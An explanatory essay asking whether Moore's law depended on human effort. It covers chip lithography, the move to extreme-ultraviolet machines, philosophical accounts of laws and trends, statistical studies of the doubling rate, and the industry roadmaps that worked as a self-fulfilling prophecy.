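# Does technological progress depend on human effort? Moore's law and the case of extreme-ultraviolet lithography

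## What Moore's law says and how chips are printed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, about every two years since 1975. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965 and later co-founded Intel. Moore offered it as a ten-year forecast, but it has roughly held for about sixty years. One view is that progress this steady would have happened in much the same way whoever had worked on it. The opposite view is that particular engineers, companies and governments made it happen and could have failed. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method of printing the finest patterns on today's chips, is a hard test for both views. It took more than thirty years to develop, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, brought it to market.

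A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A chip is a small piece of silicon with many transistors wired into circuits that calculate or store data. Manufacturers make chips in batches. They start with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across, build all the circuits on it together, then saw it into separate chips. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, notes that one wafer can hold a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones, and that the A16 Bionic chip in Apple's phones has 16 billion transistors.

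### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's 1965 forecast was about cost. Putting more components on a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because the same piece of silicon in the same package does more work. Past some point, adding more raises the cost per component, because crowded chips fail more often and the price of the working ones has to cover the failures. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number of components per chip, and Moore (1965) tracked how that number changed over time in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. It was about 50 when the article appeared and had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975.

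Moore had little evidence for this forecast. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the lithography specialist Chris Mack counts five data points on Moore's chart, all of them Fairchild products. The last was a chip with roughly 64 components that the company was about to release. The forecast came from doubling 64 every year for ten years, which multiplies it by 1,024 and gives 65,536.

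Moore checked that the number was physically plausible. Existing techniques could already place 500 components along an inch, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. The remaining worry was yield, the share of chips that work. Thermodynamics limits the yield of chemical reactions, but Moore saw no such barrier for chips and thought manufacturers could raise yields as far as was profitable: "Only the engineering effort is needed." His forecast therefore relied on the assumption that people would do the work because it would be profitable.

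By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, by Mack's account. A thousandfold extrapolation had missed by a single doubling.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since the single transistor of 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spaces let about 32 times as many components fit in a given area. Together these explain a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in circuit and device design, chiefly the removal of wasted space between components.

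Larger chip area had supplied a little over four doublings, finer lines five, and cleverness between six and seven. But the newest memory chips were so tightly packed that Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Area and finer lines alone had given about nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years, which was close to Moore's new forecast of one every two years by the end of the decade.

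The memory design that prompted the revision proved too error-prone and Intel dropped it, but the revised rate survived. Mack reports that the number of components on logic chips, such as microprocessors, has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. The number on memory chips, which are simpler to design, has doubled about every 18 months.

Doubling every two years means growing 41% a year. Over fifty years, that makes 25 doublings, or an increase by a factor of about 33 million. Small changes in the doubling period greatly change the result. Doubling every 18 months for fifty years gives a factor of about 11 billion, and doubling every year gives about a quadrillion. As a rough check on the two-year figure, twenty doublings from the 32,000 components of 1975 would give 34 billion by 2015. Mack wrote that year that factories could economically place more than 10 billion on a logic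 chip, which is within two doublings of the predicted number. Few actual chips had close to 10 billion, largely because designers could not keep up with what factories could print.

### What exactly doubles

Moore later joked that the term "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* collects several such remarks and gives a good example of the confusion this broad usage can cause. In September 2022, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, declared it alive and well. Both claims are defensible if they refer to different quantities.

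Moore's law, in its plain sense, is about the number of transistors per chip. That number can rise without any progress in printing if the chip gets bigger. An Intel 8080 processor of the mid-1970s covered 20 square millimetres, and Apple's M1 Max covers 425. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, corrects for chip size and is the figure that depends most directly on lithography.

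Cost per transistor is closer to what Moore had in mind in 1965. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Cost per transistor fell as density rose for decades because the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon stayed about the same. Manufacturers kept that cost steady by raising yields from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, and by using larger wafers. Lithography machines in 2015 cost 100 times as much as those of 35 years earlier, but they exposed wafers 100 times as fast. Mack estimates that the price of a transistor on a chip fell from $30, in 2015 dollars, to about a billionth of a dollar.

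By then, increases in density no longer reduced costs as much as they once had. According to Mack's figures, the cost of a given area of finished silicon rose about 10% a year over the decade to 2015, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year. Together, these changes still made a transistor about 17% cheaper each year, but that saving would disappear if silicon costs rose much faster.

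In the popular version of Moore's law, computer performance doubles every 18 months. Moore attributed this version to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year doubling of components with the increasing speed of each transistor. A related measure is price-performance, the number of computing operations per second per dollar of hardware. It matters most to people who buy computers, and it depends on chip design and prices as well as transistors.

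### Why smaller also meant faster, until about 2005

For about thirty years the choice among these quantities hardly mattered, because they all improved together. Moore had noticed in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out the rules, now known as Dennard scaling. Under these rules, if engineers reduce a transistor's voltage in proportion to its dimensions, chips get denser and faster without getting hotter.

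The arithmetic is short. Suppose every dimension and every voltage shrinks to 0.7 of its old value.

- Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, since 0.7 squared is about a half.
- Each one switches about 1.4 times as fast.
- The energy of one switching event depends on the transistor's capacitance, which falls to 0.7, and on the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.49. The product is about 0.34.

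Power per unit of area is the product of all three changes, 2 × 1.4 × 0.34, which is almost exactly 1.

Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to a little over 1 volt, then barely moved from the "130 nanometre" generation of the early 2000s onward. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and the lower the threshold, the more current leaks through when the switch is supposed to be off. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, explains that this is unavoidable because leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, on a scale set by the thermal energy of the electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switching event falls only to 0.7 of its previous value with each generation. The same calculation then gives 2 × 1.4 × 0.7, so each generation run at full speed would produce about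 twice as much heat per square millimetre as the one before.

Designers had also used up their margin on power. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density in microprocessors rose about thirtyfold from the mid-1980s, even as voltages fell. This was mainly because designers doubled clock frequency each generation, faster than transistors were speeding up.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) presents Dennard scaling as necessary because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. That is fair for the decades up to about 2005, but transistor counts kept rising afterwards. Chipmakers stopped raising clock frequencies and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on a chip. As a result, a forecast of transistor counts could no longer be used to predict how fast a program would run.

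### How a pattern gets onto silicon

Lithography prints a circuit pattern onto a wafer by shining light through a mask, or reflecting it off one, onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.

The manufacturer first deposits a thin film on the wafer, then covers the film with the coating, called resist. The wafer goes into the lithography machine, where light picks up the pattern from the mask, and optics shrink the image, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the resist. Each exposure covers a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so the machine shifts the wafer and repeats the exposure until the wafer is full.

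Light makes the most common kind of resist soluble, and a developer washes away the exposed areas, leaving the pattern as gaps in the resist. Hacker's *How ASML took over the world* describes the next step, etching, in which a charged gas such as chlorine or bromine carves the material left bare by the gaps while the remaining resist protects the rest. Depending on the layer, the manufacturer may then fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, or fill the carved channels with metal to make wires. The manufacturer then removes the leftover resist and sends the wafer back for the next layer.

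According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each has to line up with the ones below to within nanometres. Only the finest layers need EUV, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. For the others, chipmakers use the older and cheaper deep-ultraviolet lithography (DUV), with wavelengths of 248 or 193 nanometres. Each wafer is exposed dozens of times, so the cost of a chip depends heavily on a machine's throughput, the number of wafers it exposes per hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, a DUV machine, has exposed up to 4,600 wafers in a day, or about 190 an hour.

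### The limit on how fine a machine can print

Light spreads when it passes a fine pattern, and this sets a floor under the size of what a machine can print. The rule is known as the Rayleigh criterion:

**smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA**

The smallest feature is usually the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and spaces. This width is also called the half-pitch, where the pitch is the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. In air it cannot exceed 1. Since 2003 ASML has put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer in its DUV machines, which raises NA to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The last term, k1, covers everything else about the process, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the lighting. Its physical limit is 0.25, according to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*.

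That limit follows from the way an image forms. A mask with regularly spaced lines splits the light into a beam that goes straight on and others that leave at an angle on either side. The finer the lines, the wider the angle. The optics must catch at least one angled beam along with the straight one, because the straight beam alone would light the wafer evenly. When light hits the mask straight on, the optics can catch an angled beam down to a pitch of wavelength / NA. Each line is half the pitch wide, so k1 is 0.5. Tilting the light lets the straight beam enter at one edge of the optics and an angled beam at the opposite edge. The two beams can then be twice as far apart, so the pitch can halve and k1 drops to 0.25. At any finer pitch, the second beam misses the optics.

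The formula gives these values for the three kinds of machine at the leading edge:

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | NA | Wavelength / NA (nm) | Floor at k1 = 0.25 (nm) | Smallest feature (nm) | k1 this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV with water | 193 | 1.35 | 143 | 36 | about 40 | 0.28 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 41 | 10 | about 13 | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 25 | 6 | about 8 | 0.33 |

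At 40 nanometres, DUV was already close to its physical limit, and ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), the chip industry's shared schedule of technical targets, gave 40 nanometres as the limit for a single optical exposure. To print finer features with the same light, chipmakers turned to multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or processing steps, each of which adds to the cost.

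The step to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14, but the smallest feature shrank only about threefold, mostly because the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect, was lower. Nearly all materials absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses, and the first production models had a numerical aperture of only 0.33. Newer machines, called High-NA EUV, recover part of that loss with larger mirrors. One of them, ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, prints features 1.7 times smaller than its predecessors do in a single exposure, which allows 2.9 times the density.

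A wider cone reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp, in inverse proportion to the square of the numerical aperture. *High-NA EUVL*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, predicts that this depth will shrink by a factor of two to three, which forces chipmakers to use much thinner resist.

The formula also covers only the optics, and the resist can limit how fine the lines get too. *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) reports that in one tin-based resist, the molecular clusters sit 1.8 nanometres apart, nearly a quarter of the width of an 8-nanometre line. imec still came close to the target in 2025. Its *High NA EUV lithography* reports metal lines at a pitch of 18 nanometres, so 9 nanometres per line, from a single exposure.

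### Node names

Chipmakers sell their technology under names such as "7 nanometre" and "5 nanometre". Each name stands for a node, a generation of manufacturing, and is not a result from this formula, though it sounds like one. In the 1980s the industry named nodes after the capacity of the memory chips of the day. By the early 1990s it had switched to the size of the shrinking features, and for a while the number reflected that size. Since then, each new number has been about 0.7 times the previous one. Shrinking the features by that factor would double density, but their real dimensions have not followed the names.

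The industry roadmap that The Chip Letter cites gives "5 nanometre" chips a pitch of 48 nanometres between transistor gates and 36 nanometres between the finest metal wires. imec uses the names differently, listing metal pitches of 36 to 40 nanometres under "7 nanometre" and 28 nanometres under "5 nanometre". By either measure, the wires of a "5 nanometre" chip are between 14 and 18 nanometres wide. That is far too fine for one DUV exposure, but one EUV exposure can just print them.

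## Laws, trends and what it means to depend on effort

If Moore's law were a law of nature, it would hold no matter who worked on chips or how hard. If it is a trend, it depended on something that could have failed. The philosopher Karl Popper made the distinction between laws and trends central to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), an attack on the idea that history follows laws of development.

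### Popper's distinction

For Popper, a law is a universal statement that a certain result follows whenever and wherever certain conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls a trend a singular existential statement, meaning a claim that something rose or fell during a particular period of history.

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints Popper's example of a thread that breaks under any weight above one pound. This is a law about threads of that make, but it does not by itself predict that any thread will break. Someone also has to hang, say, two pounds on one. Popper calls facts like this initial conditions, and trends depend on them too. Marx had observed that the means of production accumulate, but Popper doubted that they would go on accumulating in a rapidly shrinking population. People who forget the initial conditions end up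 believing in "absolute trends", which supposedly continue whatever the conditions are. To avoid this mistake, Popper recommended trying to imagine the circumstances in which a trend would disappear.

It is easy to imagine conditions that would end Moore's law. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, points out that if the world economy broke down, or the market for microprocessors disappeared, chipmakers would have too little capital and too little reason to continue. Moore's law is therefore a trend by Popper's definition.

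Astronomers predict eclipses without attaching any "if", but Popper replied that they can do so only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. The chip industry is not isolated, since it borrows money and sells into changing markets, and it never builds the same generation twice. Jordan (1963) writes in *Philosophy and Ideology* that a forecast from a trend assumes that the initial conditions persist, and that they are more likely to have changed the further ahead the forecast reaches.

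Popper also argued that no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know. Moore's law is consistent with this, even though each doubling needed new techniques, because Moore forecast the rate of doubling and not the techniques behind it. The memory design he based his 1975 revision on failed, but the rate he had forecast held anyway.

### Does the regularity survive an intervention?

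Popper's standard excludes most statements in economics and biology because few are universal, yet some of the statements it excludes plainly explain things. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) proposed a test that does not require universality. A relation between X and Y is invariant, and can explain Y, if it still holds when someone intervenes on X. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X and does not coincide with a change in Y's other causes.

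A falling barometer reading usually precedes a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, so the reading does not explain the storm. By contrast, adding charge to a wire strengthens the electric field around it, by an amount engineers can calculate beforehand. Woodward's example of a mere accident is the statement "All the coins in my pocket are dimes." It would pass the test only if putting any other coin in the pocket turned that coin into a dime. A relation can also hold under some interventions and fail under others. Woodward thinks this is typical of the social sciences, which have many invariant relations and few laws.

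Moore's law fits this test awkwardly because it relates the number of transistors to the date, and nobody can intervene on the date. Chips get denser because of the work engineers do over that time. The test therefore has to be whether the doubling rate holds when the conditions that underlie it, such as spending or competition, change.

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, cites Moore's account of one such effort in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. Moore recalled that chipmakers noticed they were introducing a new manufacturing generation every three years and started moving to one every two years to get ahead of the competition. "We changed the slope," he said. If each generation doubles density, density grows thirty-twofold in a decade at the faster pace, compared with about tenfold at the slower one.

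IBM did something similar with hard disks. For about 35 years it increased their density by roughly 25% a year, a comfortable pace for a company that owned the patents. Then smaller rivals began improving faster, and in 1990 IBM set itself a target of 60% a year. By the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. According to the internet pioneer Larry Roberts, the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before telecommunications was deregulated in about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards.

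None of these cases is a clean intervention in Woodward's sense, because IBM changed its target in response to changes by its competitors, and deregulation came at about the same time as optical fibre. They are still strong evidence against the idea that the rate of progress stays the same whatever people decide. If chipmakers had kept to three-year generations, the curve would probably have been shallower, and Moore's law gives no reason to think otherwise.

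### Laws that hold other things being equal

Economists use a weaker notion of law. When the price of a good rises, people buy less of it, other things being equal. If incomes rise at the same time and people buy more, the law survives, because other things were not equal. Mody puts Moore's law in this family. Like supply and demand, it reflects both stubborn materials and human inclinations, and public pronouncements can influence it. (The historian David Brock goes further and compares it to legislation, a target that the industry's leading institutions agreed on.)

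*In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper* (Rozov, 1997) defends regularities of this modest kind. Popper thought there were either universal laws or none, but Rozov recommends looking for stable combinations of local or "middle-range" laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson similarly objects that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible.

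This reply seems right as far as it goes. The law of demand also holds only because of what people do, and it is still considered a law. But the "other things" are hard to state. "Transistor counts double every two years unless something slows them down" is compatible with any history. A more informative version would say that counts double about every two years as long as several firms compete, buyers want more computing, smaller transistors are also cheaper, and companies can afford the research. Anyone can check those conditions separately from the doubling. But this version makes progress depend on the conditions, and people who think the progress would have happened anyway want to deny that.

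A relation between research effort and improvement would be a better candidate for a law than a relation between date and improvement. Companies can raise or cut their research effort, so Woodward's test at least applies to the first relation.

### Was the rate ever steady?

Historians disagree about whether there is a steady rate to explain. Mody writes in *Moore's Regula* (2017) that the law accurately described the pace of chipmaking for almost half a century, while Tuomi concluded in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that it was never valid.

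Part of Tuomi's case is that Moore kept changing what the law described. In 1965 Moore was counting components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips, whatever they cost, and in 1979 he described the curve as a limit on what was achievable. Most of the Intel chips on his 1979 chart fell below that limit by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Chips can also be dated in very different ways. The 16-kilobit memory chip dates from 1976 if we use the year customers could first buy one, and from about 1983 if we use the year manufacturers shipped the most.

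Tuomi then counted transistors on Intel's microprocessors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Some of that slowdown came from packaging, because Intel had put the fast memory for some of these processors on separate chips. When it moved the memory onto its Celeron processor in 1998, the count jumped from 7.5 million to 19 million within a couple of months.

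But Tuomi's own figures show that "never valid" is too strong. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every two years would have given about 52 million by 2000, which is a quarter too many, while doubling every 18 months would have given almost 1.5 billion. The evidence counts strongly against the 18-month version and against smooth progress from year to year, but the two-year average holds up fairly well.

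*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) argues that the law is really several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips for 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that he could hardly find a product from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Leaving those years out was reasonable for a chart of what factories could do at their best. But in 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in two widely read articles without that qualification, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

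Mollick's results for the following period fit Moore's prediction better. He plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months, a curve that accounts for 76% of the variation. He objects that the 26-month figure became part of the law only afterwards, since Moore had predicted only something close to two years. Choosing the rate after seeing the data is a serious fault in a law, because it leaves almost no way for the law to be wrong. It matters less for a trend, where the fact to explain is that the rate, whatever it was, stayed about the same for so long.

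*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) is the most careful statistical test of Moore's law. It tracks transistor density, rather than the number of transistors per chip, using the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. In an exponential model with one change of rate, density doubles every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. The slower rate is consistent with Moore's two years because chip area was doubling every 8.3 years, so the number of transistors per chip doubled about every 25 months.

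The simple exponential fits badly, however. The data stay above or below the line for long stretches, and every chip after 1999 lies above it. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit from a series of six S-shaped waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. The midpoints of successive waves are between 6 and 11 years apart. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the last wave to the arrival of DUV in commercial production in the 1990s, and the earlier ones to changes such as new kinds of transistor.

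The six-wave model has 18 adjustable parameters for at most 55 yearly values, so it is unsurprising that it fits somewhat better than an exponential. But the score that Burg and Ausubel used penalises extra parameters, and the waves still score better, at −46 against −26 for the exponential (lower is better). A more serious reservation is that nearly all the later data come from Intel. A flat stretch means that Intel sold nothing denser that year, perhaps because it was still earning back its investment in the previous generation. Other chipmakers may not have paused at the same time. But if the waves are even roughly right, the straight line on the usual chart averages over a series of separate advances, each of which people had to make.

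### The air-speed curve

Kelly's favourite example of a successful trend forecast comes from the US Air Force, which wanted to know early what to fund because new types of aircraft took decades to design, approve and deliver. In 1953 its Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest flying machines to date. The Wright brothers flew at 6.8 kilometres an hour in 1903 and at 60 in 1905. The record passed 1,000 in 1947 and stood at 1,215 by the end of 1953.

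According to the writer Damien Broderick, whom Kelly quotes, extending the curve implied that a machine would reach orbital speed within four years and that journeys to the Moon would follow soon after. Nobody yet had the technology for either. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon twelve years later.

The correct forecast of 1957 is less impressive than it seems, because an equally natural choice of curve would have made it wrong by decades. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 28,000 kilometres an hour, 23 times the 1953 aircraft speed record. From 1905 to 1953 the record rose about twentyfold, doubling every 11 years. At that rate aircraft would have reached orbital speed in about 2003. Measuring from the first flight in 1903 brings the date forward to 1983. To arrive at 1957, the analysts must have drawn a curve that kept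 getting steeper, or included rockets.

Even in Broderick's version, the Air Force's Moon journeys depended on its willingness to pay for the research and engineering, and two rival governments proved willing to pay.

Jet speeds eventually stopped following the curve. In 2009 Carl Anderson, an engineer at IBM, used aircraft as a warning about Moore's law, saying that their performance had grown exponentially until they reached the speed of sound. Planes kept setting speed records for a while after that, but the record of about 3,530 kilometres an hour set by an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane in 1976 stood for decades. Kelly argues that the two trends fared differently because going faster or building bigger takes ever more energy, whereas shrinking a circuit does not. This explanation is plausible, and the energy required is exactly the kind of condition Popper asked for. Someone looking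 only at the speeds recorded up to 1953 could not have told that rockets would continue the curve and jets would not.

### Four ways to depend on effort

The statement that progress on chips depends on effort can mean at least four things:

- **Some effort:** if nobody worked on chips, they would not improve.
- **Growing effort:** keeping up the same pace takes more and more research.
- **Particular institutions:** progress needs certain companies, government programmes or arrangements between them.
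- **Particular people:** progress needs certain individuals, whom others could not have replaced.

If progress requires growing effort, it requires some effort, but otherwise one of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, an industry might need ever more researchers without needing any particular one of them.

It also matters which outcome is said to depend on effort. Losing a company might prevent a technology, delay it, or lead to a different machine that does the same job. In IO+'s *The limits of innovation* (2026), Maarten Voncken, a research director at ASML, gives an example of a change in form. If chipmakers can no longer shrink circuits as fast in two dimensions, he says, they can build upwards in a third.

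Kelly himself thinks that the direction of progress is inevitable but its speed is not. He guesses that if Soviet communism had won the Cold War, chips would still have improved exponentially, but more slowly. This view seems hard to refute, because a technology that has not arrived can always arrive later. Claiming that a technology "would have come anyway" is therefore not very informative unless the claim includes a date.

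If every company and government cut its spending on chip research to zero, progress would stop, apart from small improvements made by factory staff. Hardly anyone disputes this. Even Moore, in his 1965 forecast, assumed that engineers would do the work.

Kelly disagrees with Burg and Ausubel about what would happen if everyone instead held research spending at today's level for good. Kelly expects chips to improve exponentially under "constant linear effort", so on his view the curve would stay roughly as it was. Burg and Ausubel write that each new wave required exponentially growing investment, and if they are right, the curve would flatten. For example, if the last doubling took two years and each further one needs 50% more research than the one before, the next four doublings on a fixed budget would take 3, 4.5, 6.75 and about 10 years, or about 24 years in total instead of 8.

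A freeze of this kind mostly affects when technologies arrive, but it could also prevent one from arriving if a project needs more money at one time than the frozen budget allows. Voncken says the industry is limited for now by economic viability rather than technical possibility.

Intel's exit from memory chips in the mid-1980s was a rough test of whether progress depended on a single leading firm. Intel had led the technology for 15 years and had a one-megabit chip ready. But as Tuomi recounts, producing it would have required about $400 million in new facilities at a time when nobody was making money from memory. After Intel left, memory chips kept getting denser at about the same rate.

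This does not show that firms are replaceable in general. Intel left because of overcapacity and strong competition, so other firms were already there to replace it. Firms driven out by rivals are the easiest to replace, and Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes removals that coincide with a supply of replacements.

Mollick describes an earlier case with the 64-kilobit memory chip. American manufacturers tried experimental designs that would prepare them for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded an older design and reached the market almost two years before them, at about the date the industry expected. Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would have held up the whole generation.

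The Japanese firms were ready because their government had organised a research programme from 1976 to 1979. It brought together five electronics companies, and the state paid about a quarter of a billion dollars, 40% of the cost. So the timing of the chip depended on a second group of firms being able to make it, rather than on any single American firm. The chip's form also changed, since buyers got an improved old design instead of an experimental new one.

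EUV has no such second group, because only ASML sells the machines. Losing ASML now would cause a long delay at the very least, but losing it in 1990 might have mattered much less if another company had taken up the work. A claim that a firm was necessary should therefore include the date from which it was necessary.

Without Moore, someone else would probably have published a similar chart. Tuomi says that many people in the field knew about the regular doubling by 1965, and Kelly reports that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had presented the benefits of shrinking circuits at a 1960 conference with Moore in the audience. It is less clear that companies would have planned around that chart in the same way.

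Voncken estimates, from impression rather than measurement, that 99% of innovation consists of small steps taken by many people. If that is roughly right, losing one engineer usually delays a project and perhaps changes a detail of the design. Engineers as a group may still be indispensable, just as a factory can lose any one of a thousand people without much harm but cannot lose all of them.

Kelly argues that even if everyone else agreed Moore's law was over, a single maverick who pushed ahead would get the others competing again. This may have been true when a handful of people could make a leading chip. But by 2002, according to Tuomi's figures, a new factory cost about $2 billion, so a maverick would first have had to persuade somebody to pay for one.

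## Moore's law as a prediction that guided those who fulfilled it

Chipmakers could use Moore's chart to decide what to build and by when. If enough of them did so, the forecast helped to produce the steady growth it described, as Moore himself came to think.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for predictions of this kind, which are false at first but become true because they change how people act. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagines a solvent bank that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. This happens only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not alter its orbit. Popper called the idea the "Oedipus effect", according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology.

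People act on a self-fulfilling prophecy because they expect it to come true, and nobody has to order them to. An engineer's optimism that chips will improve is only a good or bad guess if nobody acts differently because of it. A binding plan also differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy, because someone can punish those who miss its targets.

Moore's law fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy imperfectly. His example was a false rumour about a bank, whereas Moore's forecast extended a trend already under way. Chips would surely have improved even if nobody had read Moore's article, but it is unclear whether they would have improved as fast or as regularly. The law's long success cannot settle this, since, as Merton warned, the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

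### Why a firm keeps to a date it doubts

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, resists, masks and designs, which come from different companies. A machine that projects a sharper image is of little use without a resist that can record it. The companies also can't see much of one another's research. Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum that Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left basic research to firms like IBM and RCA. As other chipmakers copied Intel, long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments.

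All of them have to start early. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) puts the lead time for trial versions of tools and materials at two to three years before the first factory needs them, and the research has to begin earlier still. A shared date solves the problem in steps:

1. The trend leads everyone to expect the next generation in a certain year.
2. Each supplier works backwards from that year to decide when to start.
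3. No supplier can inspect the others' laboratories, but each assumes that they are aiming for the same year. A tool that is ready two years early has no resist to work with, and one that is two years late may find that customers have bought a rival's.
4. Chip designers start work on products for transistors that nobody can yet manufacture.
5. Most of the pieces are ready at about the same time, the generation arrives roughly when expected, and people trust the next date a little more.

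Even a chipmaker that doubts the predicted date has reason to keep to it. Suppose it thinks the next generation has only a one-in-three chance of arriving on time. Getting ready too soon would waste $100 million, while missing the generation would cost $1 billion in lost sales. Keeping to the date then has an expected cost of about $67 million, compared with about $333 million for slowing down. The chipmaker therefore keeps to the date, which makes the generation more likely to arrive on time.

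Moore described this pressure in 1996, when he wrote that everyone in the industry knew firms would fall behind if they did not stay on the curve, "So it sort of drives itself." Firms could fall behind quickly. According to the ITRS, each new generation took up 20% to 30% of the industry's manufacturing capacity within a year of entering production.

### SEMATECH and the roadmaps

For a long time, the shared date was only an informal expectation, but the industry gradually built institutions around it. The first was SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American chipmakers founded in 1987 because they were losing market share to Japanese firms. The US Defense Department paid about half of its budget until the mid-1990s. SEMATECH soon concentrated on the companies that supplied its members with equipment, since a chipmaker could not keep to a schedule if its suppliers fell behind.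 It later helped run the industry's roadmap by organising meetings and lending staff.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, had started that roadmap in 1992. In 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the international one, known as the ITRS. Experts rewrote it every two years and updated the tables in between. The 2005 edition involved 1,288 experts, just over half from chipmakers, a fifth from suppliers of equipment and materials, and another fifth from consortia, research institutes and universities.

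They started by asking what the industry would need to stay on Moore's law, and answered with tables covering the next 15 years. For memory chips, for example, the 2005 tables set the half-pitch of the finest metal wires at 80 nanometres in 2005, 45 in 2010 and 14 in 2020. Colours showed how confident the experts were. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution, yellow that they knew of one that needed more development, and red that nobody knew of any. A separate mark showed where a stopgap would do at first.

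People in the industry called the red areas the "Red Brick Wall". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) defines a red brick in two ways, as a requirement with no known solution or as something that needs billions of dollars of research. An early edition of ITRS placed most of the red within five years' reach. The 2005 edition complained that readers tended to treat every number as certain to come true, whatever its colour. The editors meant the red numbers as warnings of where progress might end, and hoped researchers would make them false. Merton called this kind of prediction, which fails because people react to it, a "suicidal prophecy".

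Companies that took part in the roadmap did not commit to meeting its targets, and the editors asked that nobody use the targets in legal disputes. But the editors accepted that the roadmap was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies used it to measure themselves against each other.

The series ended in 2016. By then only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were still making the most advanced logic chips, and a group that small could settle dates with its suppliers directly. The engineering society IEEE took over with a broader roadmap, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, which also covers whole computing systems. The 2022 edition still carries the disclaimer that it is for technology assessment only.

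### Economics, belief and legislation

Moore wrote in 2005 that his law "is really about economics". In remarks that Kelly collects in The Technium, Carver Mead, the electrical engineer who named the law, went further and called it a matter of "human belief", which moves people to put their energy behind a goal. Mead thought the law continued because people had "permission to believe" that it would.

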